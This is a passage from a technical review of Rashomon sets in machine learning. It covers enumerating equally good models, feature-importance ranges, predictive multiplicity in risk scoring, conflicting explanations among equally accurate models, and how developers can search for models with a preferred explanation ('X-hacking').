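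The sets that remain can still be very large. On Monk2, an artificial test problem, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ good trees in 46 seconds. On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of 15% and a low penalty on leaves, it found $10^{12}$. Many of these trees share branches, so TreeFARMS can save memory by storing each shared branch only once. If the set still takes too much memory, TreeFARMS can draw trees uniformly from it.

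With the full list of good models, a developer can calculate model class reliance exactly, as the minimum and maximum reliance on each feature among those models. On the COMPAS data, at a 5% tolerance, features that count prior offences generally had high maximums, so some good trees relied on them heavily. In a survey about coupons for a bar, the features for how often the driver visits bars had both the highest minimums and the highest maximums, so a developer could not have hidden this reliance by choosing a different good tree.

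TreeFARMS scales poorly with the number of features. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, is faster but doesn't guarantee a complete list. For each possible split, it uses a fast routine to build one decent tree below the split, and drops the split if the result is over the threshold. This can lose good trees, because a better tree below the same split might have met the threshold. On 22 datasets with an exact list for comparison, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of the good trees on average, and on most datasets it recovered all of them. The table compares its running time with that of TreeFARMS and SORTeD, another exact method, for trees up to five questions deep and a tolerance of 3%.

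| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

("Did not finish" means that the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.)

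Heile and colleagues point out that once the list exists, a single pass through it finds the best model for any secondary goal, such as fairness or agreement with expert knowledge. A lender could use the same pass to find the good tree that relies least on postcode, and an auditor with the same data could use it to find out that such a tree exists.

These lists cover only small trees. Trees qualify based on how well they perform on the data used to build them, so some of the listed trees will do worse on new cases.

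### Ranges that hold up when the data change

The complete list of good models can differ greatly from one sample to the next. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap resamples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across the resamples. They measured reliance on a feature as a difference in loss, where 0 means no reliance. For the same feature, reliance among the good trees ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would call the feature dispensable based on the first resample but essential based on the second.

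Their solution is to average over resamples. For each resampled dataset $\mathcal{D}_b$, they find the Rashomon set and compute the share of its models whose importance for feature $j$, written $\phi_j$, is at most $k$. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is the expected value of that share:

$$RID_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_b}\left[\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{D}_b} : \phi_j(f, \mathcal{D}_b) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{D}_b}|}\right]$$

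The result is a distribution of importance for each feature. Models that are good on many resamples count for more than those that are good on only a few.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this on four artificial problems where they knew the process that generated the data. They built an interval for each feature from a single training set, then used 500 new datasets to measure how much the true process relied on each feature. Their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while each alternative method almost always missed it for at least one feature. They also repeated the analysis on 50 independent datasets per problem. On the noisy problems, the median overlap between intervals from different datasets was 0.69 (where 1 is a perfect match), compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and variable importance clouds.

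The distribution is less useful for measuring how freely a developer can choose a model. In a study of HIV-infected cells, Donnelly and colleagues estimated a 78.4% probability that the gene LINC00486 has some importance to a good tree. Yet in 96.2% of resamples, the range of reliance on that gene included zero. A biologist deciding which gene to study next should use the first figure. But a developer who wants to avoid a feature needs only one good model that does without it, so the second figure is more relevant to that choice.

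To connect its results to the true process, the method must also assume that models close to the truth in loss are close to it in feature importance. Redundant features make this assumption harder to justify. The lender's income-only and postcode-heavy models had the same loss, but their reliances on postcode were 1.00 and 1.68.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds, by contrast, that Rashomon sets are stable under small shifts in the data. The two results are compatible because a bootstrap resample changes the data much more, leaving out about 37% of the original cases on average. Xin and colleagues prove a related guarantee for trees. If a developer removes a share $s$ of the cases, the new best tree was already in the old Rashomon set as long as the tolerance was at least $2s$ divided by the old best score. With a best score of 0.20, a 10%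 tolerance covers the removal of at most 1% of the cases, far less than the 37% that a bootstrap resample leaves out.

### What makes the set large or small

Researchers measure the size of a Rashomon set as the number of good models or as the fraction of all models in the class that are good. Semenova, Rudin and Parr introduced this fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recommend counting distinct functions, or distinct patterns of predictions, rather than parameter settings, since different settings can produce the same function.

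The tolerance has the most direct effect on size. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues prove in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that the set grows very quickly with the tolerance, and that in large datasets the average member has as much extra error as the tolerance allows. They treat every possible way of deciding the cases as a model, and a similar but simpler count shows why both results hold. Suppose each changed decision on 1,000 loans adds exactly one error. A tolerance of one percentage point lets a model differ from the best one on up to ten loans, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten loans from 1,000. Doubling the tolerance allows up to 20 changes, and there are about $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 loans. Roughly 99% of the models within the smaller tolerance differ on exactly ten loans, because there are far fewer ways to choose nine or fewer.

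When outcomes are noisy, changing a decision reduces expected accuracy less. Suppose every applicant has a 45% chance of defaulting. Refusing one of them instead of approving lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1 (0.55 − 0.45), so the same tolerance now allows 100 changed decisions, and the number of possible patterns rises to about $6 \times 10^{139}$. Ordinary models could produce only a tiny fraction of these patterns, but noise also increases the number of good models in real model classes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, randomly flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good trees with TreeFARMS. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. Datasets that were hard to predict before any noise was added, such as COMPAS and the FICO credit data, also had more good trees than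 the nearly clean ones.

A richer model class usually contains more good models, but they make up a smaller share of it. Semenova and colleagues computed this share, called the Rashomon ratio, on 19 datasets, for trees one to seven questions deep and for linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. For trees, this is because each extra level of depth creates many more bad trees than good ones. A developer's options depend on the number and variety of good models, while the ratio is the chance that a model picked at random is good. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that, even with a tolerance of five percentage points, only around $10^{-37}$ per cent of trees are good.

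Noise can also raise the ratio by leading analysts to choose simpler models. If a model errs on 10% of cases and 20% of outcomes are flipped at random, its error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases. Analysts who check for this choose simpler models, and a larger share of simple models are good. When Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as noise increased. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets rests mainly on experiments, and that they studied mostly one kind of loss.

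If they are right, developers have the most choice in some of the areas where people most want explanations. Whether someone will reoffend within two years, for example, depends partly on things that no dataset contains, such as whether they will find a job. Rudin adds that a large set is likely to include simple models that are as accurate as complicated ones, so developers may be able to choose one that people can read.

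A small test set leaves more models statistically indistinguishable, and a small training set makes ordinary retraining produce more varied models. Poiret and colleagues (2023), cited by Apicella and colleagues, found that explanations within a Rashomon set tend to become more consistent as training data increase. But more data won't eliminate the alternatives if the tolerance stays the same. The lender's income-only model has a loss within 1% of the best possible no matter how many loans the lender collects.

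### Why a sample understates the range

Most developers and auditors can't list the set, so they train some models, keep the good ones and report how widely those models vary in their reliance on a feature. Leaving aside errors in measuring each model, this range can be too narrow but never too wide, because every model they keep belongs to the full set.

The gap can be large even with plenty of data. In the lender's linear example with a correlation of 0.95 between income and postcode, reliance on postcode ranges from 1.00 to 1.73 among all models within 1% of the best loss. Suppose the lender fits the formula 100 times, each time to 10,000 new loans. The standard error of the weight on postcode is about 0.032, so nearly all of the 100 weights will fall between 0.22 and 0.38, and reliance on postcode will range from about 1.10 to 1.28. All 100 models are well within the tolerance, but none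 comes close to either end of the true range, because fitting minimizes the loss and doesn't search for extreme values of reliance.

Drawing good models at random would not solve this either. If one good model in 1,000 has the reliance a developer wants, 100 random draws will include no such model about 90% of the time. A developer who deliberately searches for one doesn't depend on luck. Dai and colleagues found that a randomly chosen good model was much less fair than the fairest one they could find by optimising. There is no obvious reason why reliance on a feature would be different.

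With a full list of good trees, researchers can check directly how much retraining misses. In the 46 seconds that TreeFARMS took to find $10^8$ good trees on Monk2, one common sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and others, which refitted trees to many subsets of the data, found about 20,000. Most of these trees were outside the tolerance. Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set, and say that they could discover this only because they had the full list. They also found that a uniform sample of about a quarter of the listed trees was usually enough to recover the true range of reliance, but drawing such a sample requires the full list.

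More recent samplers are designed to find varied models. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, proposes one that works with any model class and any loss and returns a small set of good models with diverse attributions. On one synthetic task and five real datasets, it found at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A complete list already includes every good model in its class, so any wider range presumably comes from models that the list did not cover. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the search across several model classes and their hyperparameters, and finds that feature importance can vary substantially between classes.

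A narrow range is reassuring only if someone searched hard for models that would widen it. If an auditor retrains a lender's model 100 times and postcode matters in every copy, the lender may still have had a good model without postcode, because retraining shows only what ordinary training tends to produce. A wide range can also mislead if its extremes come from overfitted models. An auditor can check for overfitting by testing those models on new cases, but can't test models that the search never found.

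### Neural networks and language models

Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a neural network. The weights vary continuously, and the loss has no simple shape that would let researchers approximate the set with an ellipsoid or search it with a pruning rule. Instead, they train the network many times and keep the good models. Apicella and colleagues call this collection an empirical Rashomon set, and stress that it contains only the models their training procedure could reach.

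They trained 100 copies per pool because the share of copies within the tolerance had roughly settled by then, though the range of explanations may not have. For image classifiers, the agreement between attributions hardly changed as they raised the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. A higher tolerance may still give a developer more choice, because they only admitted more copies from the same pool, all trained for accuracy in the same way, and no one had searched for networks with unusual attributions.

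Their networks were also small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units for tabular data and 20 layers for images. Even so, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at least two good networks disagreed on up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, the figure was typically below 20%.

Another approach is to freeze most of a large network and vary only the last step. Dong and Rudin passed 1,572 pictures of cats and dogs through VGG16, a pretrained image network, and fitted logistic models to the resulting features. They sampled 417 good models and sorted them into four groups by which features they relied on. They then took one model from each group and altered a photograph of a dog to increase that model's confidence that it showed a dog. For two of the models, the changes added a dog's head in the air above the animal's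 back, and for the other two they added an eye there. Good models can therefore differ even when they share almost all of a network, but the experiment did not test how much the shared part could vary.

There is little direct evidence for large language models. Apicella and colleagues cite Bogaert and colleagues (2024), who found that language models with similar accuracy but different hyperparameters can give substantially different explanations for the same inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could give an equally good model that works differently inside. This is plausible, but the results it cites on conflicting explanations come from much smaller prediction models, not from repeated training of large language models.

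The same paper proposes narrowing the set by fixing a library of concepts before training and requiring every model to compute its output from them. This should make the models easier to compare, because they all use the same concepts, but they may still differ in which concepts matter. The lender's models also use the same fixed inputs, income and postcode, and the reasons for the same refusal still differ between models.

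Better evidence would be expensive because it would require many full training runs of a large model, differing only in seeds or settings. It's also unclear which loss should define the set, because a language model does many tasks and two models that tie on one test may score very differently on another. Evidence from smaller networks makes it likely that large ones also have many equally good alternatives, but no one has measured how much the explanations of those alternatives differ.

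## Do equally good models give one person different decisions and different reasons?

Model reliance describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset. A refused applicant asks more narrowly whether another good model would have approved the loan and, if not, whether it would have refused for the same reason. Good models can disagree on the decision but agree on the reasons, or the reverse, so researchers measure the two kinds of disagreement separately.

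### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of conflicting decisions. Both compare a reference model $h_0$ with the other models in its Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one good model changes. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that any single good model changes. For $n$ people,

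$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity allows a different model for each person, while discrepancy requires one model for everybody. Here is an invented example with five applicants and three models:

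| Applicant | Outcome | Reference model | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | refuse (wrong) | approve | approve |
| 2 | repaid | approve | refuse (wrong) | approve |
| 3 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | approve (wrong) |
| 4 | repaid | approve | approve | approve |
| 5 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each model is wrong about one applicant, so all three are equally accurate. Model B reverses the reference model's decisions on applicants 1 and 2, and model C reverses those on 1 and 3. Each changes two of the five decisions, so discrepancy is 40%. Ambiguity is 60% because three of the five applicants (1, 2 and 3) get a different decision from model B or model C.

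When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong. Their disagreements therefore can't outnumber their combined errors. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error rate plus the tolerance. The discrepancy in the table reaches this limit, since twice 20% is 40%. If a lender's best model was wrong on 2% of cases and the tolerance was one percentage point, switching models could change at most 5% of decisions.

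Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy because it combines the changes that different models make. In an example from Marx and colleagues, four linear models each misclassify a different quarter of 100 cases. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four, so discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

### Conflicting predictions about defendants

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight US datasets about rearrest or failure to appear in court. They used linear models, for which a solver can find exact answers if it has enough time. To measure ambiguity, they looked for the most accurate linear model that reversed the reference model's prediction for each person. If that model's error was within the tolerance, the person counted as ambiguous. To measure discrepancy, they looked for the model within the tolerance whose predictions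 differed from the reference model's for the most people.

One of the eight datasets contained COMPAS records, which were used to predict rearrest for any crime. The best linear model had an error rate of 32.7% on the training data. For 44% of people, at least one model within one percentage point of that error rate gave a different prediction (ambiguity). Switching to the model that disagreed most with the best one changed 17% of predictions (discrepancy). Overfitting does not explain the conflict, because these two models still disagreed on 15.1% of predictions for new cases, where their error rates were 34.5% and 33.4%. Across all eight datasets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

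The racial difference comes from a separate COMPAS dataset, on rearrest for violent crime. At the same tolerance, at least one good model changed the prediction for each of 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of Caucasian defendants. These figures are ambiguities, which combine the changes made by all the good models, so switching to any one of them could change fewer predictions. Still, the choice of model could matter to a far larger share of the African-American defendants.

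Ordinary retraining would have missed most of these conflicts. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the any-crime data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They conclude that such a search can detect conflicts but can't rule them out. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that a simple set of retrained models can be enough to identify people whose predictions conflict. That may be right for people on whom good models often disagree, but retraining could easily miss someone whose prediction changes under only a few unusual models. A developer could still search for those models deliberately.

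A second criterion may not settle which model to use. On the any-crime data, Marx and colleagues looked for good models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others. They found 102 good models that were also within 1% of the smallest gap.

The number of good models is an equally poor guide to conflicts in their predictions and in their explanations, as Apicella and colleagues also found.

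### Conflicting risk scores

Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extend both measures to these probabilities. They show why this is needed with two models that have almost the same loss (0.41 and 0.42) and make identical yes-or-no predictions, but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0% respectively. If a bank charged interest according to risk, this person's loan could cost much more under the second model, even though both models would approve it.

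Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a person's viable prediction range as the span from the lowest to the highest score that any good model gives that person. To find it, they choose a target score for the person, fit the best model that reaches the target, and check whether its loss is within the tolerance. They repeat this for other targets. A score counts as conflicting if it differs from the reference model's score by at least a chosen amount. The table shows their results for a 1% tolerance and a difference of at least 20 percentage points.

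| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the sleep apnoea data, almost every patient's score changes by at least 20 points under some good model, but no single good model changes the scores of more than 1.2% of patients by that much. A developer could therefore choose a good model that substantially changes almost any one patient's score, but not one that does so for many patients at once.

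In the rearrest data, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic defendants, 49% for Caucasians and 39% for African Americans. In Marx and colleagues' violent-crime data, by contrast, ambiguity for African Americans was about twice that for Caucasians. The group most affected by the choice of model therefore depends on the task and on what counts as a conflict. One possible cause of these group differences is that a small group follows a different pattern from the majority. In experiments with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found much more ambiguity in such a group. They also found that people with scores near 50% were especially likely to have ambiguous predictions.

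*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* reports a more reassuring result for RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The study used records of about 17,500 releases to build new scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. These models agreed on individual predictions much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

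The RisCanvi results differ from the COMPAS results partly because the RisCanvi study measures self-consistency, which is the chance that two models drawn at random agree about a person. If 99 out of 100 models agree about someone and one does not, two random models will agree 98% of the time, but ambiguity still counts that person as having conflicting predictions. The researchers also required every feature to push the risk in the direction that prison staff would expect, which leaves less room for disagreement. Their result is good evidence that typical good models can agree about most people, but a deliberate search might still find an exception.

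Even complete agreement among models does not show that a prediction is right. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images on which equally good networks consistently agreed on the wrong diagnosis. Averaging several models can reduce conflicts, but two small ensembles can still disagree about the same person (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*).

### Why the same decision can have different reasons

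Highly accurate models can disagree on only a small share of decisions, but their reasons can differ on every case. For example, two models that never made a mistake would make the same decisions, yet one could rely on a variable and the other on an exact copy of it.

Brunet and colleagues explain why reasons can vary so much. Accuracy depends on a model's predictions for the people in the data. An explanation for one applicant also depends on the model's shape around that applicant, meaning how the prediction would change if their income or postcode were different. Good models can differ there in three respects:

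- The prediction itself, which determines the decision.
- The slope, or how quickly the prediction changes with each feature, which strongly affects which features get the credit.
- The distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, which determines what an applicant would have to do to get a different decision.

Equally good models can give one person different decisions for similar reasons, or the same decision for different reasons. If two models have the same baseline and make the same prediction for an applicant, the applicant's Shapley values add up to the same total under both. But the models can divide that total between the features very differently, even giving one feature a large positive value and another a large negative one.

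Brunet and colleagues showed this by training 200 neural networks on artificial data with two features, changing only the random seed. They kept the best 3%, which had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%, and mapped how much the networks' predictions and slopes differed at each point. Predictions differed more in regions with little data, but this was a poor guide to where the slopes differed. At one point they highlight, the networks largely agreed on the prediction, but their slopes pointed in very different directions.

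### When a reason reverses

The worst conflict for an applicant is a reversal, where a feature counts against them under one good model and in their favour under another. For linear models, Brunet and colleagues work out when this can happen. With features measured from their averages, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is $\phi_k = \theta_k x_k$, the weight times the applicant's value. The applicant's value is fixed, so the Shapley value can change sign only if the weight does. With squared error, the good models' weights fill an ellipsoid centred on the best model's weights. If the features are independent of one another, the weight on feature $k$ can be anywhere in the range

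$$\theta_k^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{v_k + \alpha}}$$

where $\theta_k^*$ is the best model's weight, $v_k$ is the variance of the feature and $\alpha$ is the strength of any penalty on large weights. A reversal is possible when this range includes both positive and negative weights. That happens when the best weight is close to zero, and a feature that varies little has a wider range.

Correlation between features also widens the range, as in the earlier linear example where postcode and income each have a true weight of 0.3. If a model changes the weight on postcode by $d$ and adjusts the weight on income as well as possible, its loss rises by $d^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The weight on postcode can therefore move by up to $\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\rho^2)}$ in either direction. With a 1% tolerance, this gives:

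| Correlation | Largest change in weight | Range of weights on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.02 to 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.41 to 1.01 |

A reversal first becomes possible at a correlation of about 0.943, which is also where the lender can first drop postcode altogether, since a weight can't change sign without passing through zero. At 0.99 the reversal can be large. Take an applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both postcode score and income, and compare the good models at the two ends of the range:

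| | Lowest weight on postcode | Highest weight on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on postcode | −0.41 | 1.01 |
| Weight on income | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Shapley value of postcode | +0.41 | −1.01 |
| Shapley value of income | −1.00 | +0.40 |
| Predicted repayment | −0.59 | −0.61 |

The predictions are almost the same, and both models are within 1% of the best possible loss. Under the first model, the applicant's low income counted against them and their postcode helped, while the second model reversed both effects. With only two features, somebody would probably notice that low incomes help applicants, but a reversed weight is easier to miss among dozens of features. A rule like the one in the RisCanvi study, which fixes the direction of each feature's effect, would exclude both models, but the lender could still choose between a model that uses only income and one that uses only postcode.

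*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) extends this kind of calculation to additive models, which can fit a separate curve to each feature and add the results. The attributions are still linear in the weights, so a formula gives the lowest and highest attribution among the good models. The analyst can then report only statements that hold for every good model, such as "income counted against this applicant". The range widens with the square root of the extra loss allowed. In the lender's example with a correlation of 0.9, raising the tolerance from 1% to 4% doubles the largest change in weight to 0.46, which is enough for a reversal.

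Two features can also swap places in a ranking without either one changing sign. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a theorem that for any two features in the same correlated group, training can produce one model that ranks the first feature higher and another that ranks the second higher. One supporting step is argued only informally, and the theorem doesn't cover how often training produces each ranking, so experiments are needed to find out how common such conflicts are in practice.

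### Explanations in credit and insurance

Brunet and colleagues measured conflicting explanations on three public datasets, using models that predicted missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency on loans, and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they compared two sets of good models. One, the varied set, contained the best 36 models from their search over model families and settings. The other, the seed-only set, contained 100 models trained with the best configuration but different random seeds.

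They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people per dataset and compared every pair of models within each set. The table gives the average chance that two models had different top three reasons for a person, and the chance of a contradiction, where a top-three reason under one model had the opposite sign under the other. (Two models had the same top three if they shared the features and their signs, in any order.)

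| Dataset | Different top three, seed-only | Contradiction, seed-only | Different top three, varied | Contradiction, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 51.1% | 2.3% | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Loan delinquency | 35.6% | 2.4% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Car insurance | 43.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 13.0% |

Changing only the seed often changed the top three reasons but rarely reversed one of them. Such reversals were much more common in the varied sets. A developer who tries several model families and settings therefore has much more choice of explanation than one who only retrains the same model.

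Decisions conflicted less often than reasons did. With a threshold that accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed on 4.35% to 12.7% of decisions, depending on the dataset and the set of models. Their top three reasons differed in at least 35.6% of comparisons. So even if the reasons differed every time the decisions did, two models would still give the same decision for different reasons in roughly 23% of comparisons or more.

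The "different top three" figures probably overstate how different the explanations would seem to an applicant. When the third and fourth reasons are nearly tied, a small difference between models can change the top three. The credit-card data also include several months of repayment history, and an applicant might not care which late month a model used. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises a similar concern about measures that count two models as disagreeing when they pick different but highly correlated features. In its comparison of several families of classifier, average disagreement on predictions ranged from 0.4% to 10.7% across datasets, although the classifiers often used different features. Contradictory reasons are harder to dismiss. For one credit-card customer, Brunet and colleagues found models with similar predictions in which the same month's repayment status was a top-five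 reason but pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

Some disagreement can also come from the software that computes the explanation. SHAP often estimates Shapley values from random samples, so two runs on the same model can give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation on small datasets, and less on larger ones. Brunet and colleagues used the same samples for every model, so the disagreement in their results comes from the models.

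### Comparing only cases where the models agree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tests this more directly by comparing explanations only where all the models make the same prediction. It uses four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. All five made the same prediction for about 68% of test cases, which gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of explanations. In 35.4% of these, the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). In a related check of 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none in common.

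On census data about income, the tree-based model XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. A company that had to explain the same prediction could therefore avoid mentioning sex by choosing XGBoost. Leaving sex out of the explanation might be weak evidence that the model is fair, since marital status and relationship can carry much of the same information.

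However, the five models were not equally accurate, with logistic regression averaging 79.2% and the tree-based models between 81.8% and 82.7%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, logistic regression would usually not count as equally good, so the 35.4% figure overstates the conflict among equally good models. The tree-based models are a fairer comparison, and their attributions had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with one another, compared with 0.42 between trees and logistic regression. In a separate experiment, the rank correlation fell below 0.5 in 10.0% of comparisons between tree-based models and 34.4% of comparisons between neural networks. Models with closer accuracy can therefore still give conflicting reasons, but how often they do depends heavily on the type of model.

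The trees that agreed perfectly when trained on the same split were copies of XGBoost with different seeds. Their agreement is weak evidence that explanations are stable. XGBoost makes few random choices under its default settings, so the copies may have been identical.

### What matching decisions leave open

Suppose the lender compares its current model with a replacement on 10,000 past applicants, and 99% of the decisions match. The lender can reasonably expect the switch to change few decisions for similar applicants, but it can't assume that refused applicants will get the same reasons. Likewise, an auditor who rebuilds the lender's model and reproduces its decisions has not confirmed the lender's explanations.

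Low uncertainty about a person's prediction doesn't guarantee that models will agree on the reasons for it either. On the credit-card and car insurance datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much models differed in their predictions for a person and how much their explanations agreed (rank correlations from −0.17 to 0.23). On the loan data, the correlations were between −0.34 and −0.58, so explanations tended to agree less when predictions differed more. A lender that sent only its uncertain cases for human review could still miss many people whose reasons depend on the choice of model.

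A developer could also change its explanations without attracting attention by switching to a model that makes the same decisions for different reasons. Every applicant would get the same outcome, so they would have little cause to ask what changed.

A developer has to compare models' explanations to find out whether their reasons agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes scoring each person by the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that make the same prediction. When four models scored above 0.7 for a person, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The paper presents these thresholds as a rule of thumb without statistical guarantees. The score also covers only trained models, so a high score doesn't rule out another good model with a different explanation.

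## How often does a search find a model that says what its developer wants?

A lender can compare the explanations of models it has already trained to see how much they differ by chance. If it wants a particular explanation, it can keep training models until one produces it. Two teams have measured how often this kind of selection works. One searched for models with a different explanation, and the other for models that reverse a decision or change a main estimate.

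### Moving the top feature out of the top three

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "X-hacking" and reported experiments on explanations. Its examples include a drug company that wants its drug to look unrelated to side effects, and an organisation that wants to show that its decisions weren't biased against a protected group. Such a developer tries different ways of handling missing data, different model families and different settings, each of which a reviewer would accept, and keeps the combination that gives the explanation it wants.

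The researchers used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, on subjects such as credit, diabetes and customer churn. On each, they trained a random forest with default settings as the reference model and used SHAP to find the feature it relied on most. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but whose top three features didn't include that one.

In the first experiment, the researchers ran automated model-selection software for an hour on each dataset. It tried many kinds of model and selected only for accuracy, and the researchers checked the explanations afterwards. On about a third of the datasets, the feature stayed in the top three for every model that beat the forest. On a similar share, it dropped out of the top three for almost all of them.

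On datasets where almost every better model demotes the feature, a developer doesn't need to search for that explanation, because anyone who tried to improve on the forest would probably end up with it. The forest's own explanation is the unusual one in those cases. Searching matters most on the remaining datasets, where only some of the better models demote the feature.

The next experiment used a directed search that rewarded models for accuracy and for giving the feature a small attribution. Within an hour, it found a suitable model on 15 of the 23 datasets. Eight of these searches took less than a minute, six took between one and six minutes, and the one on the German credit data took 55 minutes. The team used a computing cluster, so an ordinary computer would take longer. One of the quickest searches was on a blood-transfusion dataset with only four features, where a feature outside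 the top three is ranked last.

Sharma and colleagues say the directed search is about ten times faster than the undirected one. That figure depends on counting the undirected search as taking a full hour, which they did because they looked at its models only at the end.

On the heart disease data, the goal of the search made a large difference. After the hour of ordinary search, the forest's top three features had about the same importance in most of the new models, and Sharma and colleagues suggested that it might be difficult to make the top feature look unimportant. But the directed search moved it out of the top three in 24 seconds. An auditor who relied on the ordinary search could easily have concluded that there was no alternative. The effect of height also varied among the models that beat the forest. Greater height raised the predicted risk of heart disease in some, lowered it in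 some, and made little difference in others.

In a further 12-hour experiment, the team tried to make a feature's attribution as small as possible, for each of the forest's top four features on each dataset (92 features in all). They compared a search that tried models at random with one that learned from its earlier results. For most features, the learning search reached the random search's lowest attribution sooner, by three hours on average. For the rest, the random search was ahead by about 55 minutes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that learning makes the search three times faster, but they seem to have compared the two leads, not the total search times.

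For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a model that matched the forest's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that these features are robust to X-hacking. I think it is weak evidence of that, because the searches failed on accuracy alone. A longer search might find accurate models with many different explanations.

### Why some features resist

To find out what makes a feature resistant, Sharma and colleagues simulated data in which they knew how the features were related. When two features carried the same information, attribution could shift from one to the other without loss of accuracy, and a feature's effect could reverse. The less information the features shared, the less attribution could move. The effect of a feature with no substitute kept the same direction in every accurate model. The simulation covered only 50 models, so it can't rule out an exception.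 But the result agrees with the lender's linear example, where redundancy determined how far reliance on postcode could vary.

Sharma and colleagues also say that if all features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy. But a developer who tolerates a slightly higher loss can still change them a little. In the lender's linear example, where the true weights are both 0.3, weights of 0.23 on postcode and 0.37 on income would raise the loss by only 0.98% if the two features were independent. With a 1% tolerance, the lender could truthfully report that its model relies more on income, though it couldn't drop postcode. Independence therefore prevents a strong feature from disappearing or changing direction, but it doesn't fix the order of two features that matter about equally.

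Redundancy may also explain why the 23 real datasets differed so much, but so could differences in how easy the default forest was to beat.

### A low bar for accuracy

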